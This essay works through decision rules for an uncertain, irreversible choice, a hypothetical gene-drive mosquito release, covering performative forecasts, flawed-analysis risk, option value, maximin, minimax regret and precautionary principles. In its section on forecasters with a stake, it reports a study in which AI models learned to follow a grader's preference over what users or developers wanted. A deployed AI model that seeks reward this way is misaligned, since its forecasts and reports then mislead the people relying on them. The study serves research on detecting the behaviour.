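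Suppose depositors read a forecast that their bank will fail, and some withdraw their money. If publishing a probability of p makes the chance of failure 0.1 + 0.8p, the forecast is accurate only when p = 0.1 + 0.8p, which gives p = 0.5.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
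| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only accurate forecast gets the worst score, while forecasts of 0% and 100% get the best scores even though each is wrong by ten percentage points. A forecaster normally can't change the true chance of an event, but here its choice of p does, so it can improve its score by making the outcome more predictable, for example by announcing 100% and making the bank more likely to fail.

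Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when forecasts affect outcomes, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no questions there is a near-fix. If the forecast has only a limited influence, someone can design a scoring rule whose best report is as close to accurate as they like. One rule that works for the bank gives these scores, where higher is better:

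- e^(100p) × (1 + 100(1 − p)) if the bank fails
- e^(100p) × (1 − 100p) if it survives

The best report is then 54%, which makes the true chance 53.2%. But the expected score at 54% is more than a billion billion times the expected score at 0%, so this rule is impractical for setting payments. For questions with more than two outcomes, such as which of three banks will fail first, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can get arbitrarily close. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits, which allow a simple class of scoring rules to remove the incentive to manipulate.

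A useful warning can also look like a mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a levee will fail in the next storm. The city reinforces the levee, and it holds. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.36, while a rival that gave 10% scores a better 0.01, although the first forecast may have saved the city. Over many such cases, scoring by outcomes would favour forecasters whose warnings people ignored or who gave none.

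The city could instead ask for the chance that the levee fails if nobody reinforces it. If the city then reinforces the levee and it holds, that outcome doesn't count against a forecast of 60%. But nobody can score the forecast either, because nobody sees what would have happened without the reinforcement. This is still an improvement, since leaving the forecast unscored is better than penalizing forecasters for good warnings.

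A published forecast could change the risk from the mosquitoes too. Governments might cut back on monitoring after reading 0.5% and miss an early problem, or watch more closely after reading 5%. They can largely avoid this by fixing the plan before they ask for a forecast. For example, they could ask about a release in named districts with monthly checks for five years, whatever the forecast is.

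### When a flaw is likelier than the harm

The 0.5% comes from a particular analysis, and if the analysis is flawed the number says little about the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, therefore treat a calculated risk as the probability of harm given that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the harm and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

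Suppose there is a 10% chance that the mosquito analysis is flawed, and a 10% chance of severe harm if it is. The overall risk is then 0.5% × 0.9 + 10% × 0.1 = 1.45%, almost three times the forecast of 0.5%. About two-thirds of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The possibility of a flawed argument raises the overall risk by a much larger factor when the claimed risk is smaller. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a far lower probability, less than 10⁻⁴⁰, in connection with a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Even a one in a trillion chance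 of a mistake in the argument would be more than 10²⁸ times larger than that.

Serious analyses contain mistakes. One safety argument for an earlier collider, the RHIC in New York state, took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of converting the Earth into "strange matter" was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety case, which was that the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody would be left to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

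Ord and colleagues say an analysis can fail because its theory is inadequate, its model is inadequate or its calculation is mistaken. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the theory, but their model ignored a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. For the mosquito forecast, the theory would be what ecologists know about species and gene transfer, the model might be a comparison with earlier species introductions, and the calculation would include the correction that moves raw forecasts away from 50%. If the theory had a 97% chance of being sound, the model 95% and the calculation 98%, the whole analysis would have a 90% chance of being sound.

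An obvious objection is that all these inputs are guesses. Nobody knows how likely the mosquito analysis is to be flawed, and it is even harder to estimate the risk of harm if it is. The result depends heavily on both:

| Chance of a flaw | 1% harm if flawed | 10% harm if flawed | 30% harm if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.55% | 1.45% | 3.45% |
| 30% | 0.65% | 3.35% | 9.35% |

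This objection seems right about the 1.45%, which nobody should quote as the true risk. But the governments can also use the formula in reverse, starting from the risk they would accept. If that is 1% and they think there is a 10% chance of a flaw, the risk of harm given a flaw has to be below 5.5%. They can then ask ecologists whether there is any good reason to believe that. Ord and colleagues do this for the Large Hadron Collider, asking what values would make its risk acceptable and whether anyone had argued for them.

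Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed analysis can generally overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but they argue that when the claimed risk is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. This argument is weaker at 0.5% than at one in a billion. AI forecasts of rare events can also be too high. Lee and colleagues asked their 24 models about rare events in Micropolis, a city-building game. The events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The test somewhat favoured overestimates because it included only events that the researchers already knew to be rare, but it is still a reason not to adjust every low AI forecast upwards automatically.

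Correcting a forecast for possible error can also count the same uncertainty twice. A physicist's calculation leaves out the chance that the physicist is wrong, but a forecaster may already have allowed for its own mistakes. If events to which an AI forecaster assigned 0.5% happened 0.5% of the time, that record would already include its flawed analyses, and no correction would be needed. The governments can't confirm this for the release, because showing that the rate is at most 0.5% would take about 600 comparable cases without an event. They can at least find out from the forecaster's explanation and settings whether the 0.5% includes an allowance for error.

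Another worry is that the argument would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous when neither choice has a plausible way to cause disaster, so the risks cancel out. A self-spreading genetic change, by contrast, has plausible ways to cause harm. But the correction also applies to the case for waiting, because an estimate of deaths during a delay may be flawed too.

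Independent arguments reduce the problem. Suppose a second analysis, using different theories and data, also gave a risk of 0.5%, and each analysis had an independent 10% chance of a flaw. The chance that both were flawed would be 1%. If the risk of harm were 10% when both were flawed, the overall risk would be about 0.6%. Agreement between two AI forecasters that had read the same papers would be much less reassuring.

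### Forecasters with a stake

A company that sells forecasts can have a financial interest in what they predict. A ministry that wants to go ahead may be more likely to return to a company that put the risk at 0.5% than to one that put it at 5%. The company would be paid this year, while any harm might appear after its managers had retired. An owner could also have shares in the firm that breeds the mosquitoes.

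Commercial motives can also push the other way. A company that forecasts a 0.5% chance of harm will be blamed if the harm occurs. If it forecasts 5% and the governments cancel the release, nobody can ever show that 5% was too high. A company that worries mainly about its reputation might therefore exaggerate the risk. Honest forecasters can be biased too. Ord and colleagues warn that people who hope for a certain answer tend to build models that produce it, whether they are advocates hoping for safety or protesters expecting danger.

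*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) develops scoring rules that keep experts truthful even when they have a stake in the decision, by compensating them when it goes against their interests. If the mosquito breeder stood to gain $50 million from the release, the governments would have to pay it $50 million if they decided against it. They would need to know the size of the stake, which the breeder would want to exaggerate. As Chen and colleagues point out, Boutilier's model also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast, whereas the governments are asking about harm that the release itself would cause.

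An AI forecaster can acquire something like a stake of its own during training. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The model may learn to do what its users want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These are hard to tell apart because graders usually reward what users want.

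Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained models on invented documents to make them believe that the grader wanted one thing and that users or developers wanted another, then observed which preference the models followed. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

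The experiment suggests why the source of the grades matters, though it wasn't about forecasting and o3 is now an old model. On settled questions, developers can grade a forecast by what happened, so a model has to be accurate to get good grades. Questions like the mosquito release have no outcome to use, so developers training a model on them would have to rely on the judgment of a person or another model. A forecaster trained on those grades could learn to give answers that merely seem reasonable. It could be excellent at forecasting elections but much less reliable on the release.

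A buyer can weaken some of these incentives by paying a fixed fee and wording the question so that it doesn't reveal the answer the buyer hopes for. It can also pay for forecasts from companies with opposite interests. If one company would profit from the release, another works for opponents of the release, and both put the risk near 1%, their commercial interests are unlikely to explain the agreement, though shared training data might.

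## Irreversibility and the value of waiting

The governments can release the mosquitoes now, give up on them, or run a trial and decide afterwards. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate paper by the economist Claude Henry the same year showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting when an action is irreversible and useful information is on its way.

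### Why averages undervalue waiting

Arrow and Fisher's example, as Sunstein describes it, is a government that must choose whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers, without yet knowing how valuable the forest will prove. Analysts usually replaced the unknown value with its average and chose the option with the higher total. Fisher admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that he did this too.

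OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives a numerical example of a similar choice. Preserving a forest is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it after a wait is worth 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, preserving the forest is worth 190 on average, so an analyst who compares averages preserves it for good. Someone who will learn the forest's value before choosing gets 320 or 140, which averages 230, and the extra 40 is the option value.

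In general, if A and B are the later payoffs from acting and not acting, and E means the average over what might turn out to be true, then

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The first term is the average payoff for someone who learns the truth before choosing, and the second is the payoff for someone who has to pick the option with the better average. The difference is never negative, because a person can always ignore what they learn, and it is zero if no possible news would change the choice. This reasoning assumes that nobody else reacts to the news. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) shows that more information can do harm where it triggers runs or defaults.

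Option value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. The forest calculation uses only averages, so it holds even for a government that values an even chance of 320 or 60 the same as a certain 190. Economists also use "option value" for an older idea, the premium people might pay to be sure of having something in the future. That premium depends on attitudes to risk and can be negative, so many writers call Arrow and Fisher's version "quasi-option value".

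People seem to understand this principle without doing the algebra. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will commit less today.

### The mosquito release in numbers

Suppose that releasing the mosquitoes now is worth 100 points if it causes no severe harm and −5,000 if it does. Never releasing them is worth 0. A five-year trial would reveal the truth. If release proved safe, the governments would go ahead, but the result would be worth only 60 because malaria would have gone on killing people in the meantime. If release proved harmful, they would cancel it and get 0. With a probability of harm p, the expected values are:

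- release now: 100(1 − p) − 5,000p
- wait for the trial: 60(1 − p)

These are equal when 40(1 − p) = 5,000p, so p = 40/5,040, or about 0.8%. Below that, releasing now is better.

| Chance of severe harm | Release now | Wait for the trial | Wait five years and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 59.7 | 34.7 |
| 1.45% | 26.1 | 59.1 | 0 |
| 5% | −155 | 57 | 0 |

The governments should release the mosquitoes now if the risk of severe harm is 0.5%, as the AI forecaster estimates, but wait if it is 1.45%, the illustrative figure that allowed for a flawed analysis. Severe harm is very unlikely at either figure, yet the right decision differs, so the quality of the forecast matters a great deal. An analyst who compared only releasing now with never releasing would miss this, because releasing now is the better of those two options at any risk below about 2%.

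Releasing now is the worse of the two possible mistakes. If the true risk is 1.45% and the governments release now, they lose 33 points on average compared with waiting. If it is 0.5% and they wait, they lose 15.

Delay is worth something only if it brings information. The last column illustrates this by assuming that the governments wait five years without running a trial and then choose on the evidence they have today. A late release would be worth 60(1 − p) − 5,000p, which is always less than the same release now. If today's evidence is against the release, refusing it outright is just as good as postponing it.

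*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a matching rule for companies, to invest only when deferring a project costs more than the expected value of the information gained. At 0.5%, the release meets this condition, because deferring it loses 39.8 points (74.5 − 34.7) and the trial's information is worth 25 (59.7 − 34.7). At 1.45%, it does not, because deferring loses 26.1 points and the information is worth 59.1.

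That 59.1 is the option value by the formula above. The right to postpone the release is worth less, only 33 points at a risk of 1.45%, because without it the governments would release now and expect 26.1. Fisher argued that option value equals the value of being allowed to postpone an investment, as finance textbooks define it, but OECD cites a 2014 proof by Traeger that the two concepts are distinct, though related.

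### How much depends on the payoffs and the trial

The 0.8% threshold is the loss from delay divided by the sum of the losses from delay and severe harm. If severe harm were valued at −10,000 instead of −5,000, the threshold would fall to 0.4%, and waiting would be the better choice even at the original forecast. Better forecasting cannot determine which value for severe harm is right.

If the 40 points lost to delay stood for 15,000 deaths, five years' worth at the 3,000 a year assumed earlier for the Democratic Republic of Congo, then the −5,000 points for severe ecological harm would stand for about 1.9 million deaths. Many people would find that far too high, and others would reject the comparison. Sunstein accepts that a lost species is different in kind from any sum of money, but points out that people still trade such things off against each other. The governments will also make such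 a trade-off, whichever option they choose.

Applied studies also suggest that the payoffs deserve at least as much attention as the option value. The OECD describes research on Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than how the forest's benefits were valued.

The example also assumes, optimistically, that the trial always reveals the truth. Suppose instead that the trial never raised a false alarm but missed some harmful cases, and that harm after a late release would still mean a loss of 5,000. If the trial caught 75% of harmful cases, the threshold would rise from 0.8% to about 1.1%. If it caught 40% or fewer, waiting five years for it would not be the best choice at any level of risk.

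A trial that weak is quite plausible. In the earlier breakdown of the 1.45%, the genetic change had a 5% chance of passing to another species, and a 1% risk of severe harm remained if it didn't. Suppose a laboratory study could show only whether the change passes. The governments would cancel the release if the change passed and otherwise go ahead, still facing the 1% risk. Waiting five years for this study would be worth 0.95 × (60 × 0.99 − 5,000 × 0.01), or about 9 points, well below the 26.1 from releasing now. If the study took one year and the delay reduced the benefit by only 8 points, waiting would be worth about 39 points, more than releasing now.

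### The case against waiting

The most serious objection is that malaria deaths during the trial are also irreversible. Sunstein, in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), describes precaution as paying a premium to freeze the status quo, and here the status quo includes those deaths. Rosen, in *Mosquitoes are a choice* (2026), argues that we already have the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease and only need the courage to use it.

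The calculation already includes these deaths, as the difference between 100 and 60. It would be equally wrong to leave them out or to add a further penalty because they are irreversible. But the calculation doesn't show who bears the burden of waiting. Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping a society's options open may fall on the people least able to bear it, and notes that poor countries are likely to gain most from genetic engineering. A government that decides to wait can prevent some of the deaths with more bed nets and spraying. If these measures recovered half of the 40 points, the threshold would fall to about 0.4%, so better malaria control also strengthens the case for a trial.

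Another objection to waiting is that some harms become visible only after a release. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone acts, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment produces new information, and shows that the argument for waiting can then disappear. Charlier's example is the release of genetically modified organisms.

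This objection is right if only a release would be informative. In that case, the governments are in the last column of the table and shouldn't wait. But the objection rarely applies to every part of a forecast, so the governments need to know how much of the risk comes from steps that cage experiments can test in advance.

A rival may also act first. Gene drives, the real technology behind self-spreading genetic changes, are getting closer to use, and *Malaria control*, an explainer published by SciDev.Net in November 2026, asks who will control their risks and rules in Africa. Mosquitoes cross borders, so a neighbour's release could make a government's caution pointless. If the risk is 1.45% and a neighbour might release the same mosquitoes halfway through the trial, waiting is still better than releasing now unless the chance of the neighbour's release is above about 63%.

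Going first can bring advantages, such as control over the design and the monitoring. *Investissement stratégique, incertitude et effet d'irréversibilité* (Yildizoglu, 1994) models companies that build capacity early to keep out competitors, and finds that the strategic gain must outweigh the option value lost. A government that cites a rival as its reason to hurry should be able to say what it gains by being first. It might lose less by agreeing with the rival that both will wait for the same trial.

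Finally, waiting can become permanent. The trial's results may be ambiguous, a new minister may ask for another study, and nobody is likely to lose office over deaths that a release would have prevented. At a risk of 1.45%, waiting is better than releasing now unless the chance that the governments would never act on a favourable result exceeds 56%. At lower risks, this threshold is lower.

A government can protect itself by setting in advance the date of the decision, the trial result that would lead to a release, and what it will do if the trial is inconclusive. Sunstein calls the benefit of such a commitment "precommitment value". It conflicts with option value, since a government that has bound itself can't respond to a surprise. Committing to a date and a standard of evidence, but not to a particular answer, keeps most of both benefits.

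### Acting in stages

The governments could also act on a small scale, learn from the result and then decide whether to go further. Researchers are already taking this approach with other modified mosquitoes. LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* says the findings will help inform larger studies. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that gene drives could transform the fight against malaria, but countries need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks.

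A stage preserves the option to stop only if its effects end when the programme does. South Africa's planned releases of sterile males come close to meeting this condition. According to Wits University's *The future of malaria control is … more mosquitoes?* (2026), females of the target species mate only once, so those that mate with a sterile male lay eggs that never hatch. The released males leave no descendants, so officials can end the intervention by stopping the releases. The governments could begin with a version of their genetic change that can't spread by itself. This would show whether the modified insects block malaria in the wild, but it would reveal little about the dangers of a version that spreads.

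If the governments tried the self-spreading version on an island, however, and a few mosquitoes reached the mainland by boat, the trial would become the full release. A trial with a 30% chance of escape exposes the mainland to 30% of the risk it was meant to investigate. Some harms may also appear only at full scale. For example, birds might be able to feed elsewhere if insects declined on one island, but not if insects declined across a country.

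Arrow and Fisher's result fits all-or-nothing choices best, so it is less useful for deciding how large a stage should be. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions change when partial development is possible. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, show that the prospect of learning always favours caution when reversal is impossible, but not necessarily when reversal becomes more expensive the further one has gone. Someone who expects to be well informed later will make fewer mistakes in the next step, and so can accept a first step that would make those mistakes more serious. Good monitoring might therefore justify a larger first stage for the non-spreading mosquitoes, but it can't for the spreading ones, because nobody could recall them.

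Even a stage that is biologically reversible can be hard to abandon. In a 1989 ruling that Sunstein discusses, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, reasoned that officials are less willing to tear down something already built, so if a project begins without a proper environmental review, a later one may have little effect on what they do. By the end of a first stage, the governments would have a mosquito factory and trained staff, and a minister would have announced a success. Before building the factory, they should decide which results would stop the programme.

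## Decision rules when the forecast cannot be verified

On average, releasing the mosquitoes now is the best choice if the risk of severe harm is 0.5%, and waiting for a trial is the best choice if it is 1.45%. If nobody can show which figure is closer to the truth, the governments need a way to choose without a probability they trust. Decision theorists have proposed several, and the payoffs already given, in points, allow a direct comparison:

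| | If the release would be safe | If the release would cause severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −5,000 |
| Wait for the trial | 60 | 0 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

Several of the rules also need a range for the risk. The three AI forecasts supply one, 0.5% to 5%, though the true risk could lie outside it. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases like this, where people know roughly how low or high a probability could be but not where it lies in between. In pure Knightian uncertainty, they can list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities.

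### Expected value with a corrected probability

Under this rule, the governments multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. The earlier comparison of releasing now with waiting used the same rule. At a risk of 1.45%, which allows for a flawed analysis, the governments would wait. If they instead average the three AI forecasts, the risk is 2.3%, releasing now is worth −19, and waiting is worth about 59, so they would still wait.

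The philosopher John Broome recommends this approach for climate policy, where probabilities are also unreliable. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, quote his advice to "do your best with probabilities and values". An AI forecaster may make this advice too easy to follow, because it will return a probability for almost any question. Sunstein repeats the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though it is hard to imagine anyone acting on it.

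Bradley and colleagues explain the main objection with a two-coin example that goes back to Karl Popper. Someone knows nothing about one coin and has seen the other land heads in about half of 1,000 tosses. If asked for a single probability of heads, they will probably say 50% for both, so a bet on either coin has the same expected value. Many people would still rather bet on the tested coin, which seems reasonable. Similarly, a 2.3% risk leads to the same decision whether it comes from thousands of earlier releases or from three forecasts that differ by a factor of ten.

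The governments can avoid choosing an exact probability if they only need to know which side of a threshold it is on. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it even if they don't know where in that range the benefits lie. For the mosquito release, the threshold is 0.8%, which is within the range from 0.5% to 5%, so breakeven analysis doesn't settle whether to release now. But anyone who wants to do so has to give reasons for thinking that the risk is below 0.8%.

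Sunstein argues that it is arbitrary to treat all outcomes as equally likely when nobody knows their probabilities, since ignorance is no better a reason for equal probabilities than for any others. Here, equal probabilities would put severe harm at 50% and make releasing now worth −2,450.

### Maximin

Under the maximin rule, the governments choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −5,000 for releasing now and 0 for both waiting and never releasing, so maximin rules out releasing now but leaves a tie. Waiting should win the tie because it is better than never releasing if the release is safe, and no worse otherwise.

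Maximin needs no probabilities or numerical payoffs, only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. This makes it insensitive to how likely the worst outcome is and to how much better the other outcomes could be. Under maximin, the governments would reject an immediate release even if the chance of severe harm were one in a billion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because 6 is more than 5, although the second could yield more than twice as much.

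Economists have often objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks the objection fails under pure Knightian uncertainty, because it assumes that people have probabilities to ignore. But he accepts that it can succeed when people know that a probability lies within a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. The mosquito release is closer to this second situation. If the governments trust the range of 0.5% to 5% at all, following maximin would mean ignoring that information.

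Maximin is also sensitive to small chances of error. If the trial could miss a harmful effect, however rarely, the worst outcome of waiting would be a harmful release after a reassuring trial, at −5,000. Maximin would then favour never releasing, even if the trial caught 99.9% of harmful cases. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive in special conditions.

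### Maximin expected value

A less extreme rule applies caution to the probabilities instead of the outcomes. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, gave it a mathematical foundation. The governments start with a set of probabilities, C, that they consider reasonable. They calculate each option's expected value at every probability in the set, keep the lowest, and choose the option for which this lowest value is highest:

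value of an option = lowest expected value over all p in C

| | At a 0.5% risk | At a 5% risk | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 74.5 | −155 | −155 |
| Wait for the trial | 59.7 | 57 | 57 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The governments would wait. Unlike maximin, this rule would allow an immediate release if every reasonable probability were below 0.8%.

Bradley and colleagues say the rule is arguably still too cautious, because it depends only on the lowest value. With these payoffs, it gives the same answer as calculating expected values at the top of the range. A single alarming forecast could therefore determine the decision, even if the reasons behind it were weak.

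A common remedy is to take a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values. A more pessimistic decision-maker puts more weight on the lowest. This makes little difference here. The governments would still wait with only 7% of the weight on the lowest value, because releasing now would lose far more in expectation at a 5% risk than it would gain at a 0.5% risk.

A stricter standard is to prefer one option to another only if it does at least as well at every probability in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* links this standard to the maximin version and shows that both can use the same set of probabilities and the same payoffs. Under the stricter standard, waiting beats never releasing, but waiting and releasing now cannot be ranked against each other. The minister and the campaigner could both accept that conclusion because it does not require judging which forecast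 is best, but they would still have to choose between waiting and releasing now.

The more serious difficulty is deciding which probabilities belong in the set. If the set includes every probability the evidence can't rule out, the range may be so wide that the rule becomes almost as cautious as maximin. If the governments narrow it to the values they find plausible, they need to decide how confident they must be that it contains the true probability.

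### Minimax regret

An option's regret is the difference between its outcome and the best outcome any available option would have produced in the same circumstances. Under minimax regret, the governments choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| | Regret if safe | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wait for the trial | 40 | 0 | 40 |
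| Never release | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Waiting is again the best choice under minimax regret, and this time it ranks above never releasing. Chisholm and Clarke recommended the rule for environmental policy in 1993 because it gives weight to benefits that people forgo. Under maximin, a government that delays malaria control ranks the same as one that abandons it.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson disagreed, using the example of a dying lake, which the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* retells. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and it would certainly harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the payoffs are:

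| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Minimax regret favours treating the lake, because the largest regret is 5 for treatment and 7 for doing nothing. Maximin favours doing nothing, because treatment could lead to the worst outcome, −17. Hansson argued that precaution means avoiding the worst case, so minimax regret isn't a precautionary rule. This seems to be more a dispute about the word "precaution" than about what to do with the lake.

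A stronger objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change its answer. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) describes a standard condition on rational choice, that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when someone removes other options. Minimax regret can violate this condition. Suppose the trial would cause minor damage to the test site, worth −30, if the genetic change is harmful. The largest regrets are still 40 for waiting and 100 for never releasing, so the governments wait.

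Now suppose someone proposes building a vaccine factory instead. It would earn 90 points if the genetic change proved harmful, because neighbouring countries would need the vaccine, but lose 200 if the change proved safe. The factory's largest regret is 300, so the governments reject it. But including it in the comparison raises the largest regret of waiting to 120, while the largest regret of never releasing the mosquitoes stays at 100. The governments should now never release them, only because an option they rejected was added to the list. Anyone who controls the list could use this to change the decision.

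### Precautionary principles

Many laws and treaties require precaution without specifying a formula. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment and development, contains a weak form of the precautionary principle. Under this principle, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

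Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, considers the weak form of the principle a truism, though a useful one. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its seriousness was certain. For the mosquito release, the weak form means that the minister can't dismiss ecological harm just because nobody has proved it will happen, but it doesn't tell the governments which option to choose.

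The strong form shifts the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of an activity. Scientists, lawyers and environmentalists set out this rule in the 1998 Wingspread Statement. Under this rule, the mosquitoes' developers would have to show that the release was safe before the governments allowed it, so the governments would have to wait for the trial or refuse permission.

Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Releasing the mosquitoes may damage ecosystems, but delaying the release may lead to 15,000 deaths, on the earlier illustrative figures, and refusing it may lead to more. If only safe options are allowed, the principle rules out all three. Sunstein argues that it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to feel losses more than missed gains, and to think of nature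 as benign. Someone who thinks this way will demand proof of safety from the mosquitoes' developers but not from those who want to leave malaria as it is.

Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong form is meant to make firms research the dangers of their products before any harm occurs, and that it neither demands zero risk nor ignores trade-offs. This is a good reason to make the developers run and pay for the trial. But someone still has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, and whether collecting it is worth the deaths that occur in the meantime.

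### Gardiner's conditions and Steel's reply

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting the precautionary principle to cases where maximin makes sense. He began with a choice between two options. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the probabilities, it seems foolish to risk the bullet for an extra $50. Gardiner drew on the political philosopher John Rawls for the conditions under which people should follow maximin:

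- They have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities.
- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

The mosquito release only partly meets the first condition, because the governments have a little evidence about the risk. It fails the second because waiting gives up 40 points if the release is safe, and on the earlier figures those points represent thousands of lives. It meets the last two if the governments consider severe ecological harm unacceptable.

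The main objection to Gardiner's proposal also concerns the second condition. Sunstein points out that people hardly need a principle telling them to avoid a catastrophe when they would give up almost nothing to do so. Steel adds, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, that many different decision rules agree in such easy cases. Their agreement doesn't show which rule to follow when precaution means giving up a lot.

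Steel answers the charge that precaution forbids everything by requiring proportionality, which he divides into two conditions. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that meet the first condition, people should prefer the less costly ones.

Suppose the governments adopt this version: "Avoid any option with a plausible chance of losing more than 1,000 points compared with the alternatives." It rules out releasing now, which could lose 5,000 points. Waiting could lose at most 40 and never releasing at most 100, so both precautions are consistent with the rule. Waiting is the more efficient of the two because its possible loss is smaller.

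If the limit were 30 points instead of 1,000, the principle would count against all three options, as Sunstein says. Steel would reject this version because he also requires that uncertainty not lead to paralysis. His reply therefore shows that a precautionary principle need not contradict itself. But the result now depends heavily on where the limit is set, and people who regard 15,000 deaths as a catastrophe will object to any limit that excludes those deaths.

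Formal versions of the principle can conflict with other sensible rules. Stewart examines a version in which an option is unacceptable if it has a greater chance of catastrophe than the alternative, and both are acceptable if their chances are equal. Suppose two malaria programmes each have a 1% chance of catastrophe, but one has a 66% chance of a good result and the other 33%. This version permits either, although the first is clearly better. Stewart's proof of the conflict depends on the equal-chances clause, and Stewart acknowledges that a defender could drop it and let other considerations break the tie. But Stewart also proves a conflict for a second version without that clause, so dropping it doesn't solve the problem for every formal precautionary principle.

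### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, starts from the options instead of the forecast. Analysts use a model to test each option in many possible futures, without first deciding how likely each future is. They look for the conditions in which an option fails, change the option to make it less vulnerable to them, and test it again. They aim for an option that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if another would be best in the most likely one.

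SEDAPAL, a water utility in Lima, Peru, used this approach. By 2013 it had drawn up a $2.3 billion plan to increase the city's water supply between 2015 and 2044, according to *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru*. Future demand and the effects of climate change were very uncertain, so Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, tested the plan's investments across many futures. They found that the utility could ensure a reliable supply without building every project, saving about 25% of the investment costs, or more than $600 million. It could also postpone lower-priority projects until it knew more about the climate and demand.

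A strategy can be robust only against the futures that analysts think to include. The original plan, for example, did not specifically address whether the utility could manage droughts, so that question needed further study.

The governments could run a small version of this analysis by varying three inputs:

- the risk of severe harm: 0.5%, 1.5% or 5%
- the loss if it happens: 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 points
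- the share of harmful cases that the trial catches: 50%, 75% or 100%

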